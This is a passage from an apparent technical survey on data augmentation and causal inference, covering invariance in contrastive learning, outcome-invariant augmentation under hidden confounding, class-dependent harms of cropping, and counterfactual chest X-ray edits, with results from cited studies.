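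On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a simple classifier on ReLIC's representations was 70.3% accurate, against 69.3% for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method that used the same augmentations. The gain was larger on damaged photographs, where ReLIC's error score was 76.4 and SimCLR's was 87.5. A network trained on labels scored about the same as ReLIC, at 76.7. BYOL, which doesn't contrast images, had a lower error score of 72.3, and ReLIC with BYOL's architecture lowered it to 70.8. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects, ReLIC made fewer errors than SimCLR (77.4% against 81.7%), but the network trained on labels made far fewer (63.9%).

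Mitrovic and colleagues also added their loss to a program that learns to play 57 Atari games. The program outscored human players on 51 of them, compared with 49 using SimCLR's loss and 34 using augmentation alone. The explicit penalty therefore seems to help, most clearly in the comparison with SimCLR on damaged pictures. These results can't confirm the causal assumptions, because penalizing differences between copies could make a model more robust whether or not content and style are independent.

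### Red cars, yellow cars

Both theories define content as what the augmentation leaves unchanged, but a later task may need what it changes. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, give the examples of telling red cars from yellow ones, identifying birds by their colour, and working out which way up a photograph should be. Training an encoder to ignore colour or rotation favours discarding the information these tasks need.

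They measured this loss of information with MoCo, another contrastive method, on 100 ImageNet classes. After training the encoder, they fitted a simple classifier to predict which of four orientations a photograph was in, a task where guessing would give 25% accuracy. The classifier's accuracy was 61.1% when the encoder had trained without rotations and 43.3% when it had trained with them. Accuracy in classifying objects also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%. Giving both copies of an image the same random rotation raised orientation accuracy only to 45.5%, and object accuracy fell further, to 78.1%.

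The encoder had lost only some of the information about orientation, whereas under the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues it would have lost all of it. But checking labels would not have ruled out the rotations, because a rotated car is still a car.

Mitrovic and colleagues concede in a footnote that choosing augmentations implicitly defines which aspects of the data are style. Their theorem assumes that later tasks depend only on content, so it doesn't cover a task about colour when colour is treated as style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues concede this too and advise particular care in medical imaging. They add that style may help even with a task that isn't about style, because it can be correlated with the label. But using only content is the best policy if style may change in the worst possible way after training.

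Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to learn several representations at once. Their method, LooC, makes extra copies of each image. One copy has the same rotation as the original view but different colours, and another has the same colours but a different rotation. In one representation, only copies with the same rotation count as matching, so it has to keep information about rotation while ignoring colour. A second keeps colour and ignores rotation, and a third ignores both. All three share most of the network.

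Adding rotations this way gave 65.2% accuracy on orientation, higher than without any rotations, and 80.2% on objects. A version that keeps the separate representations and joins them scored 46.1% on a collection of 1,010 plant and animal species, compared with 36.2% for ordinary MoCo. Much of that difference comes from the larger network and the additional augmentations. When Xiao and colleagues gave MoCo the same augmentations and several output branches, it reached 43.4%, compared with 45.9% for their method.

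Keeping more information can also hurt, because the later classifier may rely on the wrong part of it. Adding the texture-sensitive representation to the fully invariant one lowered accuracy on damaged photographs from 48.0% to 44.1%, while adding the rotation-sensitive one raised it to 52.6%. Texture is a strong cue on clean ImageNet photographs but becomes unreliable with blur or noise. LooC postpones the choice of what to ignore until there are labels, which helps if the labelled data resemble the data the model will be used on. If they don't, the classifier may learn to rely on a spurious feature that the augmentation would have removed.

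*Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) adapts the idea to music recordings. The method applies random augmentations as usual and records which ones each copy of a recording received. In the representation that should stay sensitive to a given augmentation, two copies of a recording count as matching only if neither received that augmentation. This avoids building a special set of copies for each augmentation, and the same method would work for images.

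### Learning the counterfactuals from data

People could also try to learn the causal equations and compute X(z) from them, instead of designing transformations by hand. Wang and Veitch note that this requires either detailed knowledge of the causal structure or some further assumption about the distributions. Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that data from three sufficiently different settings are enough to recover the causal graph and its equations, if the same invertible equations hold in all three and only the noise differs. The recovered equations can then be used to answer counterfactual questions.

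Their experiments use synthetic data, and their result applies to measured variables with no hidden common causes. To apply it here, someone would have to record the lighting and the disease separately from the photograph, and know about the district. Invertibility again rules out the black photograph, because it lacks the details of the patient's eye needed to work out what a photograph with the flash would have shown.

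## Augmentation under hidden confounding

In the retinal photographs, the label causes the input, but when a dermatologist grades a rash from a photograph, the input causes the outcome. Enlarging the rash in the picture would therefore raise the grade. Working out how much it would rise requires the average outcome Y under do(X = x), an intervention that sets the input X to x.

Under hidden confounding, ordinary training can teach a model an association that isn't causal. Suppose some clinics have strict graders, who rate every rash as more severe, and cameras that tint photographs blue. If the data don't record the clinic, it is a hidden confounder, and a model trained on these photographs will learn that bluer pictures get higher grades. More data of the same kind would show the same association, even though tinting a picture blue wouldn't raise its grade.

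In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues examine whether augmentation can reduce this error using only inputs, outcomes, and knowledge of some changes to the input that don't affect the outcome.

### The experiment that augmentation imitates

They write the outcome as Y = f(X) + ξ. Here f(x) is the effect of the input on the outcome, which is what they want to estimate, and ξ collects every other influence on the outcome, including the confounder. A transformation g is outcome-invariant if

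f(gx) = f(x)  for every input x

This condition is exact invariance again, applied to f instead of the recorded label. It allows two clinics to grade the same photograph differently, as long as each would give the same grade before and after the change.

Now imagine an experiment in which someone changes the tint of each photograph at random before the dermatologist sees it. If G is the random change, the grade would be

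f(GX) + ξ = f(X) + ξ = Y

which is the grade already on record. The augmented pairs (GX, Y) therefore have the same distribution as data from the experiment. Akbar and colleagues prove that this holds even if the outcome also influences the input, as sales of a product may influence its price, provided the two settle into an equilibrium.

The experiment is a soft intervention, which changes how the input arises but leaves it dependent on its usual causes. Photographs from the strict clinics are still bluer on average after the random changes, so the tint carries some information about the clinic, but less than before.

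This approach needs less causal knowledge than those that rely on counterfactuals. Wang and Veitch require that a change in the nuisance factor could have produced each altered picture, and other methods need a causal graph or a record of the confounder. With this approach, even a green tint that no camera produces is acceptable if dermatologists would ignore it. But the assumption still concerns a grade nobody observed, the one the same dermatologist would have given the altered picture.

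### A linear example

Reduce each photograph to two numbers, the size of the rash (X₁) and the blueness of the picture (X₂), and let C be the strictness of the clinic. Suppose that

Y = X₁ + C  and  X₂ = C + noise

where X₁, C and the noise are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The true effect f has a coefficient of 1 on X₁ and 0 on X₂. With unlimited data, linear regression finds the correct coefficient for X₁, but gives X₂ a false coefficient of Cov(X₂, Y)/Var(X₂) = 1/2. Adding noise of variance 8 to X₂ raises its variance from 2 to 10 and leaves its covariance with the grade at 1, so the false coefficient falls to 0.1.

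The causal error of a model is the average squared difference between its output and f(X) on the original inputs. Augmentation reduces it here from 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 to 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. But the average squared error in predicting grades at the same clinics rises from 0.5 to 0.82, because blueness helped predict strictness. If tints are instead assigned at random, with the same variance as before, the augmented model predicts grades better than the ordinary model, with an error of 1.02 against 1.5.

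The result depends on where the confounder enters and which feature receives the noise:

| How the inputs arise | Noise added to | Coefficients on X₁ and X₂ | Causal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ = C + noise | X₂ (variance 8) | 1 and 0.5 → 1 and 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.02 |
| X₂ = C + noise | X₁ (variance 8) | 1 and 0.5 → 0.11 and 0.5 | 0.5 → 1.29 |
| X₁ = C + noise, X₂ unrelated | X₂ (any amount) | 1.5 and 0 → no change | 0.5 → 0.5 |
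| X₁ = C + noise, X₂ = C | X₂ (very heavy) | 1 and 1 → 1.5 and 0 | 1 → 0.5 |

In the second row, the noise changes the size of the rash, which affects the grade. This breaks outcome invariance, and the regression loses most of the true effect. In the third row, strict clinics see larger rashes, so the model overestimates the effect of size. Changing the tint can't correct this, because the tint is unrelated to the error.

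In the last row, the clinic's strictness can now be inferred exactly from blueness, so a regression that includes blueness in effect adjusts for the confounder, and its coefficient for the rash is correct. Adding heavy noise to blueness removes the false effect of tint but also destroys this adjustment. Total causal error halves, but the estimated effect of rash size on the grade goes from correct to 50% too high.

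### When the causal error falls

For linear models with Gaussian variables and unlimited data, Akbar and colleagues prove that adding outcome-invariant noise never increases the causal error. Let V be the covariance matrix of the inputs and b the covariance of each input with ξ. Ordinary regression misses the true coefficients by V⁻¹b. The added noise is independent of ξ, so b stays the same, and if the noise has covariance A, the coefficients now miss by (V + A)⁻¹b. One can choose coordinates in which V is the identity matrix and A is diagonal, with entries d₁, d₂, … that are zero or positive. If e₁, e₂, … are the original errors in those coordinates, the causal error changes as follows:

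before: e₁² + e₂² + …  
after: (e₁/(1 + d₁))² + (e₂/(1 + d₂))² + …

No term can grow. In the first row of the table, d is 8/2 = 4 for blueness, so its false coefficient shrinks fivefold.

For the error to strictly fall, the theorem also requires the augmentation to move the input along directions correlated with ξ, and so with the confounder. This fits the table, but when the features are correlated with one another, the error can fall even if the condition isn't met. Suppose X₁ = C + N and X₂ = N, where N is independent noise. X₂ is uncorrelated with the confounder, but regression can use it to recover C as X₁ − X₂, giving coefficients of 2 and −1. Adding heavy noise to X₂ changes them to 1.5 and 0, and the causal error falls from 1 to 0.5.

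The algebra of the proof instead shows that, given outcome invariance, the causal error falls exactly when the augmentation changes the ordinary model's output. One can check for this change without knowing the confounder, but finding it doesn't help establish the invariance. For example, adding noise to rash size also changes the model's output, but that augmentation does harm.

Because of the theorem, Akbar and colleagues advise using outcome-invariant augmentation generously, arguing that at worst it acts as ordinary regularisation. They also suggest "carpet bombing", or applying every available invariant augmentation in the hope that some will affect spurious features.

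*Symmetry-Informed Causal Partial Identification* (Akbar, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) shows that invariant augmentation always dilutes confounding, in the sense that the altered input never predicts the confounder better than the original did. But it also shows that the causal error on the original inputs can still rise.

Fading the tint to a tenth of its strength shows how augmentation can increase causal error. Dermatologists who ignore tint will ignore faded tint too, so fading is outcome-invariant. But training a regression only on faded pictures raises the coefficient on tint from 0.5 to 5 to offset the fading, and the causal error on the original pictures is then 50 instead of 0.5. If only half of the training pictures are faded, the coefficient is 0.54, still slightly worse than without augmentation. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem because independent noise can only spread the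 inputs out.

### Random settings as an imperfect instrument

Economists often deal with hidden confounding by using an instrumental variable, which affects the input, is unrelated to the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the input. A cigarette tax, for example, can help estimate how price affects sales. Suppose a $1 tax raises the price by $0.80 and cuts sales by 4 packs per person. If the tax meets the three conditions, each $1 increase in price cuts sales by 5 packs per person, even if unrecorded factors influence both price and sales.

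The random setting of an augmentation, such as the amount of tint added, meets three conditions for an instrument. It changes the input, a program draws it independently of the confounder, and it can affect the outcome only through the input. But a useful instrument must also be related to the outcome, and outcome invariance means that the setting has no effect on the outcome. In the rash example, using the setting as an instrument could show that the coefficient on tint is zero, but every coefficient on rash size would fit equally well.

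Akbar and colleagues call such a variable "IV-like" and add the ordinary loss to choose among the solutions:

minimise over h:  𝔼[ (Y − 𝔼[h(GX) | G])² ] + α 𝔼[ (Y − h(GX))² ]

The first term favours functions whose average output doesn't change with the setting G, and the second favours functions that predict well. In the linear case, minimising the combined objective provably minimises the loss under the worst shift within a set range, so the method acts as worst-case augmentation. The squared size of this range is (1 + 1/α) times the variance of the random shifts, so the range grows as α gets smaller.

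With noise of variance 8 on blueness, the false coefficient becomes 1/(10 + 8/α). This is close to 0.1 when α is very large, 0.056 at α = 1 and 0.011 at α = 0.1. Ordinary augmentation with noise of variance 16 also gives 0.056. For a linear model with squared loss, protecting against the worst shift always has the same effect as adding random noise of larger variance, so the method has no advantage over stronger noise in this setting. It may be more useful when a transformation has a natural limit.

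The linear version has the same objective as anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) developed in *Anchor regression* for measured variables, such as each example's environment. Their method interpolates between ordinary regression and instrumental-variable regression. Bühlmann and Cevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, explain that when the assumptions about the instrument fail, the method may no longer find the causal coefficients, but it still minimises the worst-case prediction error over a range of shifts.

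### Simulated data and an optical device

Akbar and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated linear data with 32 features and 2,048 examples. They kept the augmented dataset the same size as the original to separate the effect on confounding from the usual benefit of more data. The augmentation added noise in all 31 directions that have no effect on the outcome. The error of ordinary regression grew as confounding increased. Augmentation reduced this error, and the IV-like method reduced it further, except when the added noise was very weak or very strong. Instrumental-variable regression alone was unstable.

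The setup of this test favors augmentation, because knowing 31 of the 32 directions determines the true coefficients up to a single multiplier. But the results were similar when the augmentation included each direction with probability of only two-thirds.

The second test used a physical device in which a laptop screen displays 3 × 3 pixel pictures, a webcam records them, and a photodiode measures the light. The webcam picture is X and the photodiode's voltage is Y. A hidden variable controls two LEDs, one shining on the webcam and the other on the photodiode. The experimenters had recorded this variable, so Akbar and colleagues could adjust for it to estimate the true effect, then withhold it from the methods they compared.

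Their score is E/(E + E₀), where E is a model's causal error and E₀ is the error of a model that assumes the picture has no effect. A perfect model scores 0, and the no-effect model scores 0.5. These are averages over 12 datasets, with standard errors of about 0.08. The last column gives the range over three ways of choosing α:

| Augmentation | Ordinary regression | With augmentation | With the IV-like method |
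|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and flips | 0.827 | 0.617 | 0.619–0.623 |
| Shuffling the pixels | 0.827 | 0.513 | 0.527–0.540 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.827 | 0.707 | 0.639–0.662 |
| All of these | 0.823 | 0.513 | 0.509–0.574 |

Akbar and colleagues conclude that the IV-like method outperforms plain augmentation, which outperforms ordinary regression. The scores support only the claim that plain augmentation outperforms ordinary regression. The IV-like method was noticeably ahead of plain augmentation only with Gaussian noise, and even there the difference was within the standard error. Every average score is also above 0.5, so by this measure no method did better than assuming the picture has no effect on the voltage.

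Shrinkage explains the result for Gaussian noise more simply than invariance does. Random noise on the pixels changes the total brightness, which ought to affect the photodiode. The noise had one-tenth of the covariance of the pictures themselves, and in a linear model this would divide every coefficient by 1.1, including the true ones. Whenever a model is worse than the no-effect model, shrinking all its coefficients towards zero improves its score. Most of the fitted models also contained squared terms, so shrinkage may be only part of the explanation. Shuffling fits the theory better, since the photodiode probably responds mainly to the total amount of light.

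### Colored MNIST as a causal effect

The third test was Colored MNIST, where the digit's colour is a misleading clue to its label. Ilse and colleagues treat this as an anti-causal problem, but Akbar and colleagues describe it as a loop in which the image determines the true label, the recorded label, which is wrong a quarter of the time, influences the colour, and the colour is part of the image. The true label doesn't depend on colour, so the loop settles after at most five steps.

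If f(x) is 1 for digits of 5 and above and 0 for the rest, the average label under do(X = x) is 0.25 + 0.5f(x). Rounding this gives f(x), so estimating the causal effect also solves the classification task.

The experiment used a small neural network, trained with slight changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. Augmentation gave a large improvement over ordinary training, and the IV-like method did best overall when α was chosen by cross-validation. It isn't surprising that these augmentations weaken a colour cue, since changes of hue clearly manipulate colour directly, although the paper says the augmentations don't.

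Akbar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing α this way is hard to justify in theory. Cross-validation measures predictions on held-out data from the same source, where a false cue still helps prediction. In the rash example, it would select the ordinary regression, whose prediction error is 0.5, over the augmented one, whose error is 0.82. Another of their methods, for linear models, estimates the overall size of the true coefficients and picks the α whose fitted coefficients come closest to that size.

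### If the outcome changes slightly

Akbar and colleagues stress that estimating a causal effect from observational data requires untestable assumptions. Outcome invariance is one of these, and it doesn't guarantee that an augmentation affects any spurious feature. They leave to future work the cases where invariance holds only approximately or is violated.

The 2026 paper addresses this by estimating a range instead of a single value. The range contains every effect compatible with the data and an assumed limit on the confounder's strength. Akbar, Zaidi and colleagues calculate it before and after augmentation. If the transformation may change f by up to ε, they widen the second range by ε at each end and keep only its overlap with the first.

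Suppose the original range is 2 to 10, the augmented range is 5 to 7, and ε is 1. Widening the augmented range by ε on each side gives 4 to 8, which lies inside the original range, so the overlap is also 4 to 8. Under a standard model of bounded confounding, the overlap provably contains the true effect if the original range does and ε is large enough. The overlap is never wider than the original range, even if the augmentation is poorly chosen.

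The ranges were tested on coloured digits with a hidden variable that affected both the tint and the label. Augmentation made the ranges 19% narrower on average and reduced the worst-case error by 35%. Treating the random settings as an instrument as well increased these reductions to 29% and 47%. The share of ranges that contained the true effect fell slightly, from 99.3% to 98.9% with augmentation alone and 98.0% with both.

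They also studied cigarette sales in the United States from 1970 to 2019. The symmetry here comes from economics, since multiplying all prices and incomes by the same factor should leave demand unchanged. Under this assumption, higher prices in a neighbouring state clearly increased a state's own sales, which suggests that people cross the border to buy cigarettes. The conclusion holds unless the cigarette tax, which they used as an instrument, badly violates the instrument conditions. As with ε, the data can't show how large that violation is.

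## Image transformations that change the label

Training programs for image classifiers tend to use the same few operations whatever the labels mean: flips, rotations, crops, colour changes and erased patches. Each of them is safe for some labels and not for others:

| Operation | Label that survives | Label that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right flip | Fluid around the lungs in a chest X-ray | Which side the fluid is on |
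| Quarter-turn | Tumour in a slide of tissue | Direction of the arrow on a road sign |
| Random crop | Chequered cloth | Academic gown |
| Change of colour | Tumour in stained tissue | Species of crow |
| Erased patch | Dog, if the patch covers only background | Dog, if the patch covers the dog |

Mirroring a chest X-ray doesn't change whether it shows pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) uses mirroring as a control that shouldn't affect a model's answer about effusion. But mirroring makes the label "left-sided effusion" wrong. It also makes a healthy chest look like one with dextrocardia, a rare condition in which the heart points to the right.

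Tissue slides have no right way up, so rotating images of them is safe. Rotating a road sign, however, can change its label. In Europe, a white arrow pointing up on a blue disc means that drivers must go straight ahead. After a quarter-turn clockwise, it means that they must turn right.

Crops are safest when the label describes a repeating pattern. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, expect a 10 × 10 chequered pattern to stay recognisable after losing up to 89% of the picture, though they didn't test this. The remaining area, about three squares by three, would still be chequered. Crops are riskier for academic gowns, which people often wear with a mortarboard, the flat square cap. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, point out that a crop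 may show only the cap but keep the label "academic gown" in training.

Randomising stain colours helped Gao and colleagues' tumour detector because the laboratory's stain is unrelated to the disease. But colour is the main visible difference between hooded and carrion crows, so changing it can change the label. On ImageNet, Kirichenko and colleagues found that strong colour changes often led models to confuse classes that differ in colour or texture.

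In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) erase either the background or the object from an image. If they erase the background from a picture of a dog, they keep the label "dog". If they erase the dog, they change the label to "not dog" and use the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to "dog". This teaches the model not to infer a dog from a lawn. But the new label is correct only if no trace of the dog remains. One of their methods fills the erased area with plain grey, which leaves a recognisable silhouette if the area follows the dog's outline. Filling it with pieces of the background avoids this.

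### How much of the picture has to stay

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, measured how cropping affects accuracy on each class. They tested six trained networks on crops of ImageNet photographs. On average, accuracy held steady until the crop kept less than about 30% of the picture. Some classes were still recognisable from 8% of the picture, while accuracy on others began to fall at about 50%. The results were very similar across the six networks, and erasing patches or changing colours gave the same kind of result. Using one cropping strength for every class will therefore produce many useless copies of some classes, even when most copies of other classes are good.

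A network's accuracy is an imperfect measure of whether the label is still correct. Networks like these usually train on random crops, so one may have learned to predict "academic gown" from a crop that shows only a mortarboard, in which case the label would count as preserved.

Angelakis and Rass trained networks on crops of small pictures of clothes, removing a share α of the height and width. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% at α = 10% and was near zero at α = 43%, where a crop still covers about a third of the picture. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% at α = 36%. They attribute the difference to cropping destroying some labels faster than others. But all the training crops at each setting were the same size, and the test pictures were whole. At α = 43%, the training data contained no complete coats, so part of the fall may come from the change of scale between training and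 test.

### Landing among another class

An altered image does the most harm when it looks like a real example of a different class, as a 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9. *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) named this manifold intrusion, where the data manifold is the set of all valid inputs, such as all images of digits. The paper is about mixup, which blends two images and their labels. An even blend of a 1 and a 5 can look like an 8, but mixup labels it "half 1, half 5".

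They prove that no classifier can satisfy both requirements:

1. Every valid digit has exactly one correct label, so a classifier that is right about all of them gives the 8 a probability of 100% for "8".
2. Mixup requires the outputs to blend in the same proportion as the images, which means 50% for "1" and 50% for "5".
3. The blend and the 8 are the same image, so the classifier can't give both answers.

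*GenLabel* (2022) uses a narrower definition, in which the blend must coincide with a real example of a third class. By either definition, the model has to misfit some of its training data.

Intrusion does not always make the model perform worse, although Guo and colleagues conclude that it must. As with the 6s and 9s, the best model still gets every 8 right if the real 8s outnumber the blends that look like them. But intrusion can do harm. *GenLabel* reports that leaving out the intruding blends raised accuracy on several real datasets.

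How often intrusion happens probably depends on the operation. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) used a network's internal representations to measure how far blends of CIFAR-100 photographs lie from the nearest image of any class not in the blend. The average squared distance was between 0.45 and 0.47 for five versions of mixup. The paper suggests that most blends fall into empty space between the classes. But it gives no distance between ordinary photographs for comparison, and a few blends could collide with another class without changing the average much. In text, intrusion seems to be common. *inversedMixup* (2026) turned blended representations back into sentences, read them, and found intrusion at every mixing proportion.

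Cropping is more likely than blending to produce an image that belongs to another class, because a blend of two photographs rarely looks like a photograph of anything. A crop from a photograph of a car, for example, can be an ordinary photograph of a wheel.

### Barn spiders and academic gowns

Balestriero and colleagues also trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with different amounts of cropping, from none to crops that could keep as little as 8% of the picture. They trained 20 networks at each setting. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns.

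The damage can carry over to other tasks. When only the final layer of the trained networks was retrained to identify 10,000 species, accuracy on one species was 70% if the original training had not used cropping and 30% if it had.

They offer a theorem as a partial explanation. If some altered copies no longer match their old labels, and the model fits all the augmented data perfectly, then it gives those copies their old labels and is wrong about them. This is true, but it concerns only the altered copies, whereas accuracy fell on ordinary test photographs. Labelling a patch of grass "dog" doesn't lower test accuracy if the test set contains no such images.

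Changed labels can't be the only reason augmentation helps some classes and hurts others. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, has the same uneven effect, and it doesn't change the images. In a statistical test at 95% confidence, cropping failed to raise accuracy for 4.5% of classes, and weight decay failed for 30.3%. The effect of cropping also depends on the network. In two newer designs, the share of classes it failed to help was only 1.0% (a vision transformer) and 0.1% (ConvNeXt).

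Balestriero and colleagues tried not cropping the classes that cropping harms, but those classes lost accuracy just as fast as before. They concluded that cropping most classes biases the model on all of them. A remedy that gave every class the accuracy it reached at its own best setting would raise overall accuracy to 79.4%, from 77.1% with the usual cropping.

### More than one right answer

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated these experiments and checked how many of the apparent mistakes were real. Earlier studies had reported falls in accuracy of up to 20 percentage points for individual classes. But ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even when several would be correct. A photograph of a graduate may show both a gown and a mortarboard, and "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes. The validation photographs also have a set of corrected labels, called ReaL. People checked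 labels proposed by large models, and a photograph can have more than one. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of them.

For the 50 classes whose accuracy fell most under the original labels, the average drop was 5 points with those labels and 1 point with the corrected ones. Stronger cropping lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the corrected labels, accuracy was highest with the strongest cropping.

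The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Choosing the 50 worst classes by one set of labels favours classes where those labels happened to be unfavourable, so another set would probably show smaller falls even if it were no better. Counting the affected classes separately under each set avoids this problem. By the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points. By the corrected labels, 37 did, and none of those lost more than 11.

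So most of the reported harm was an artefact of the labels, but not all of it. Kirichenko and colleagues looked at which classes the networks confused, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable. They sorted the confusions by how similar in meaning the two classes are and how often both labels apply to the same picture:

| Type of confusion | Example | Pictures of the first that also show the second | Share of confusions |
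|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Sunglass and sunglasses | 87% | 16% |
| Co-occurring | Sandbar and seashore | 64% | 21% |
| Fine-grained | Frying pan and wok | 9% | 53% |
| Unrelated | Bath towel and pillow | Almost none | 10% |

Confusions between ambiguous classes hardly matter. Confusions between co-occurring classes can matter, because a model trained on crops of caps may predict "academic gown" for a mortarboard on its own. The last two types make up 63% of the confusions, and most of them are still errors under corrected labels. Close crops of a frying pan and a wok may show the same curved piece of black metal but have different training labels.

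The number of training pictures also seems to matter. ImageNet has fewer pictures for 104 of its classes than for the others, and 21% of those 104 classes were among the worst affected. This fits the earlier example of rare 6s, where rotated 9s outnumbered the real 6s.

### Cropping cars to recognise wheels

If a crop of a car shows only a wheel, the model learns to label that image "car", and its accuracy on the wheel class falls. The misleading examples come from the car class, so the remedy is to crop cars less. Balestriero and colleagues instead changed the cropping of the classes that lost accuracy, which in this example means the wheel class.

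Turning off cropping for one class can make things worse. Suppose cropping produces 300 close-ups of wheels labelled "wheel" and 100 similar ones labelled "car". The best answer for such a picture is still "wheel". If the program stops cropping the wheel class, only the 100 labelled "car" remain, and the best answer becomes "car".

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore looked for classes that attracted more false positives, meaning pictures of other things that the model wrongly assigned to them, as cropping grew stronger. For up to 50 of these classes, they chose the strength that gave the fewest false positives and missed examples combined. The other classes kept the strongest cropping. The table shows accuracy by the original labels:

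| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (crops down to 8%) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class (crops down to 60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the classes that lose accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 classes that attract mistakes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The last policy recovered 2.4 of the 5.2 percentage points of accuracy that separate strong from mild cropping on the affected classes, and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. With a vision transformer, changing the augmentation for just ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. These results support the explanation that classes overlap after cropping, and they show that the bias Balestriero and colleagues described is at least partly reversible, although more than half of the loss remained.

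To find such problems, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' false positives and missed examples for each class. This comparison may still be needed when augmentation is tuned automatically. *Ctrl-A* (Christensen, Bench and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength of each operation during training, which may limit operations that hurt the model, but an operation can help on average and still hurt particular classes.

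### Separating colour from shape

None of these operations can turn a photograph of a standing patient into one of the same patient lying down. For that, people use generative models, which learn from data to produce images. The aim is to change only a nuisance factor, here the patient's position, so the label should stay the same.

*On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) analyses when an edit removes a false association. In its causal graph, several factors produce the image, such as a digit's shape, its colour and the background colour, but only the shape determines the label. Hidden confounders influence the factors, so that 1s, for example, are usually white on green. The paper assumes that no factor causes another and that the image determines all the factors exactly.

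Rotating or enlarging a white 1 on a green background leaves it white on green. CutMix, an augmentation that assembles an image from patches of others, also keeps each patch's original combination of shape and colours. These operations produce new images without weakening the association between shape and colours. Breaking that association requires choosing one factor independently of the rest.

They also define a measure of confounding. It compares what one factor says about another in the data with what it would say if someone had set it by intervention, and adds up the difference in both directions. In their graph, setting one factor has no effect on any other, so the measure works out as

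confounding = 2 × I(shape; colour)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that knowing one factor tells us about the other. With two equally common digits and two colours that match them 90% of the time, this is 1.06 bits. If random recolouring reduces the match to 70%, it falls to 0.24 bits, and at 50% it is zero.

An edit can break the association between shape and colour by randomising either one. Randomising the colour while keeping the shape leaves the label unchanged. Randomising the shape while keeping the colours can turn a white 1 on green into a white 7 on green, and the label must then change to "7". This second approach makes the shape independent of all the other factors at once, so there is no need to edit them separately. A transformation that changes the label can therefore be appropriate, provided that the label is updated to match the new image.

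Whether an image edit can remove confounding depends on the factor involved rather than on how elaborate the edit is. Reddy and colleagues write that conventional operations such as rotation and scaling can't remove confounding, which is right for colour and shape. But in Ilse and colleagues' experiment on Colored MNIST, ordinary hue changes, together with shifting, were enough to weaken a false colour cue.

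A generator used to edit images usually learns from the same confounded data as the classifier. If nearly all the 1s in that data are white on green, the generator may learn the colours as part of the digit and change them along with the shape. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that confounding makes it hard for a generator to separate the factors.

### The same chest from the other side

Xing and colleagues tested generated edits on chest X-rays. In a PA view, the beam enters through the back, and the patient usually stands. In an AP view, it enters through the front, often because the patient is too ill to stand. The view changes the apparent size of the heart and the position of other structures, so no simple filter can turn one view into the other.

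Their method follows the three steps of abduction, action and prediction:

1. An encoder compresses the X-ray. The generator then runs backwards, using the true view, sex, age and effusion status, and ends with a noise pattern that should represent everything else about the picture.
2. The program changes the view and keeps the other three values.
3. The generator runs forwards from the same noise pattern, and a decoder turns the result into an X-ray.

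The graph behind this has arrows from view, sex, age and effusion to the image. It also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences several of these variables. Heart failure, if unrecorded, would be such a factor, since it can cause effusion, enlarge the heart and keep a patient in bed. The generator may then learn that AP views come with enlarged hearts, and changing the view could add a sign of disease. Xing and colleagues write that real data probably violate this assumption and that it can't be tested directly with observational data.

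The graph implies that the noise pattern should carry no information about the view. But in the best of three generators, a simple classifier could still use the noise pattern to tell the views apart, with an AUC of 0.97. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) For effusion, the AUC was 0.57.

The edits almost always changed the view, but they were less reliable at preserving the disease. One classifier recognised the new view in 99.6% of edited pictures, while another classifier's prediction about effusion matched the original label in only 72.6%. The effusion classifier makes many mistakes itself, with an AUC of 0.86 on PA views and 0.81 on AP views, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the edit removed or added fluid. But its predictions matched the original label in 82.7% of pictures when the edit changed the patient's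 age instead, which suggests that some changes of view do alter the evidence of disease.

To see whether such edits help in training, they built datasets in which the view gave the answer away. At the strongest bias, 81% of PA pictures showed effusion and only 0.6% of AP pictures did. They trained classifiers on these data in four ways and then flipped the view of each test picture. The change rate is the share of predictions that changed:

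| Training data | Change rate | AUC on real X-rays | AUC on flipped views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data only | 0.593 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 0.468 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Standard augmentation | 0.655 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| View-flipped copies | 0.115 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

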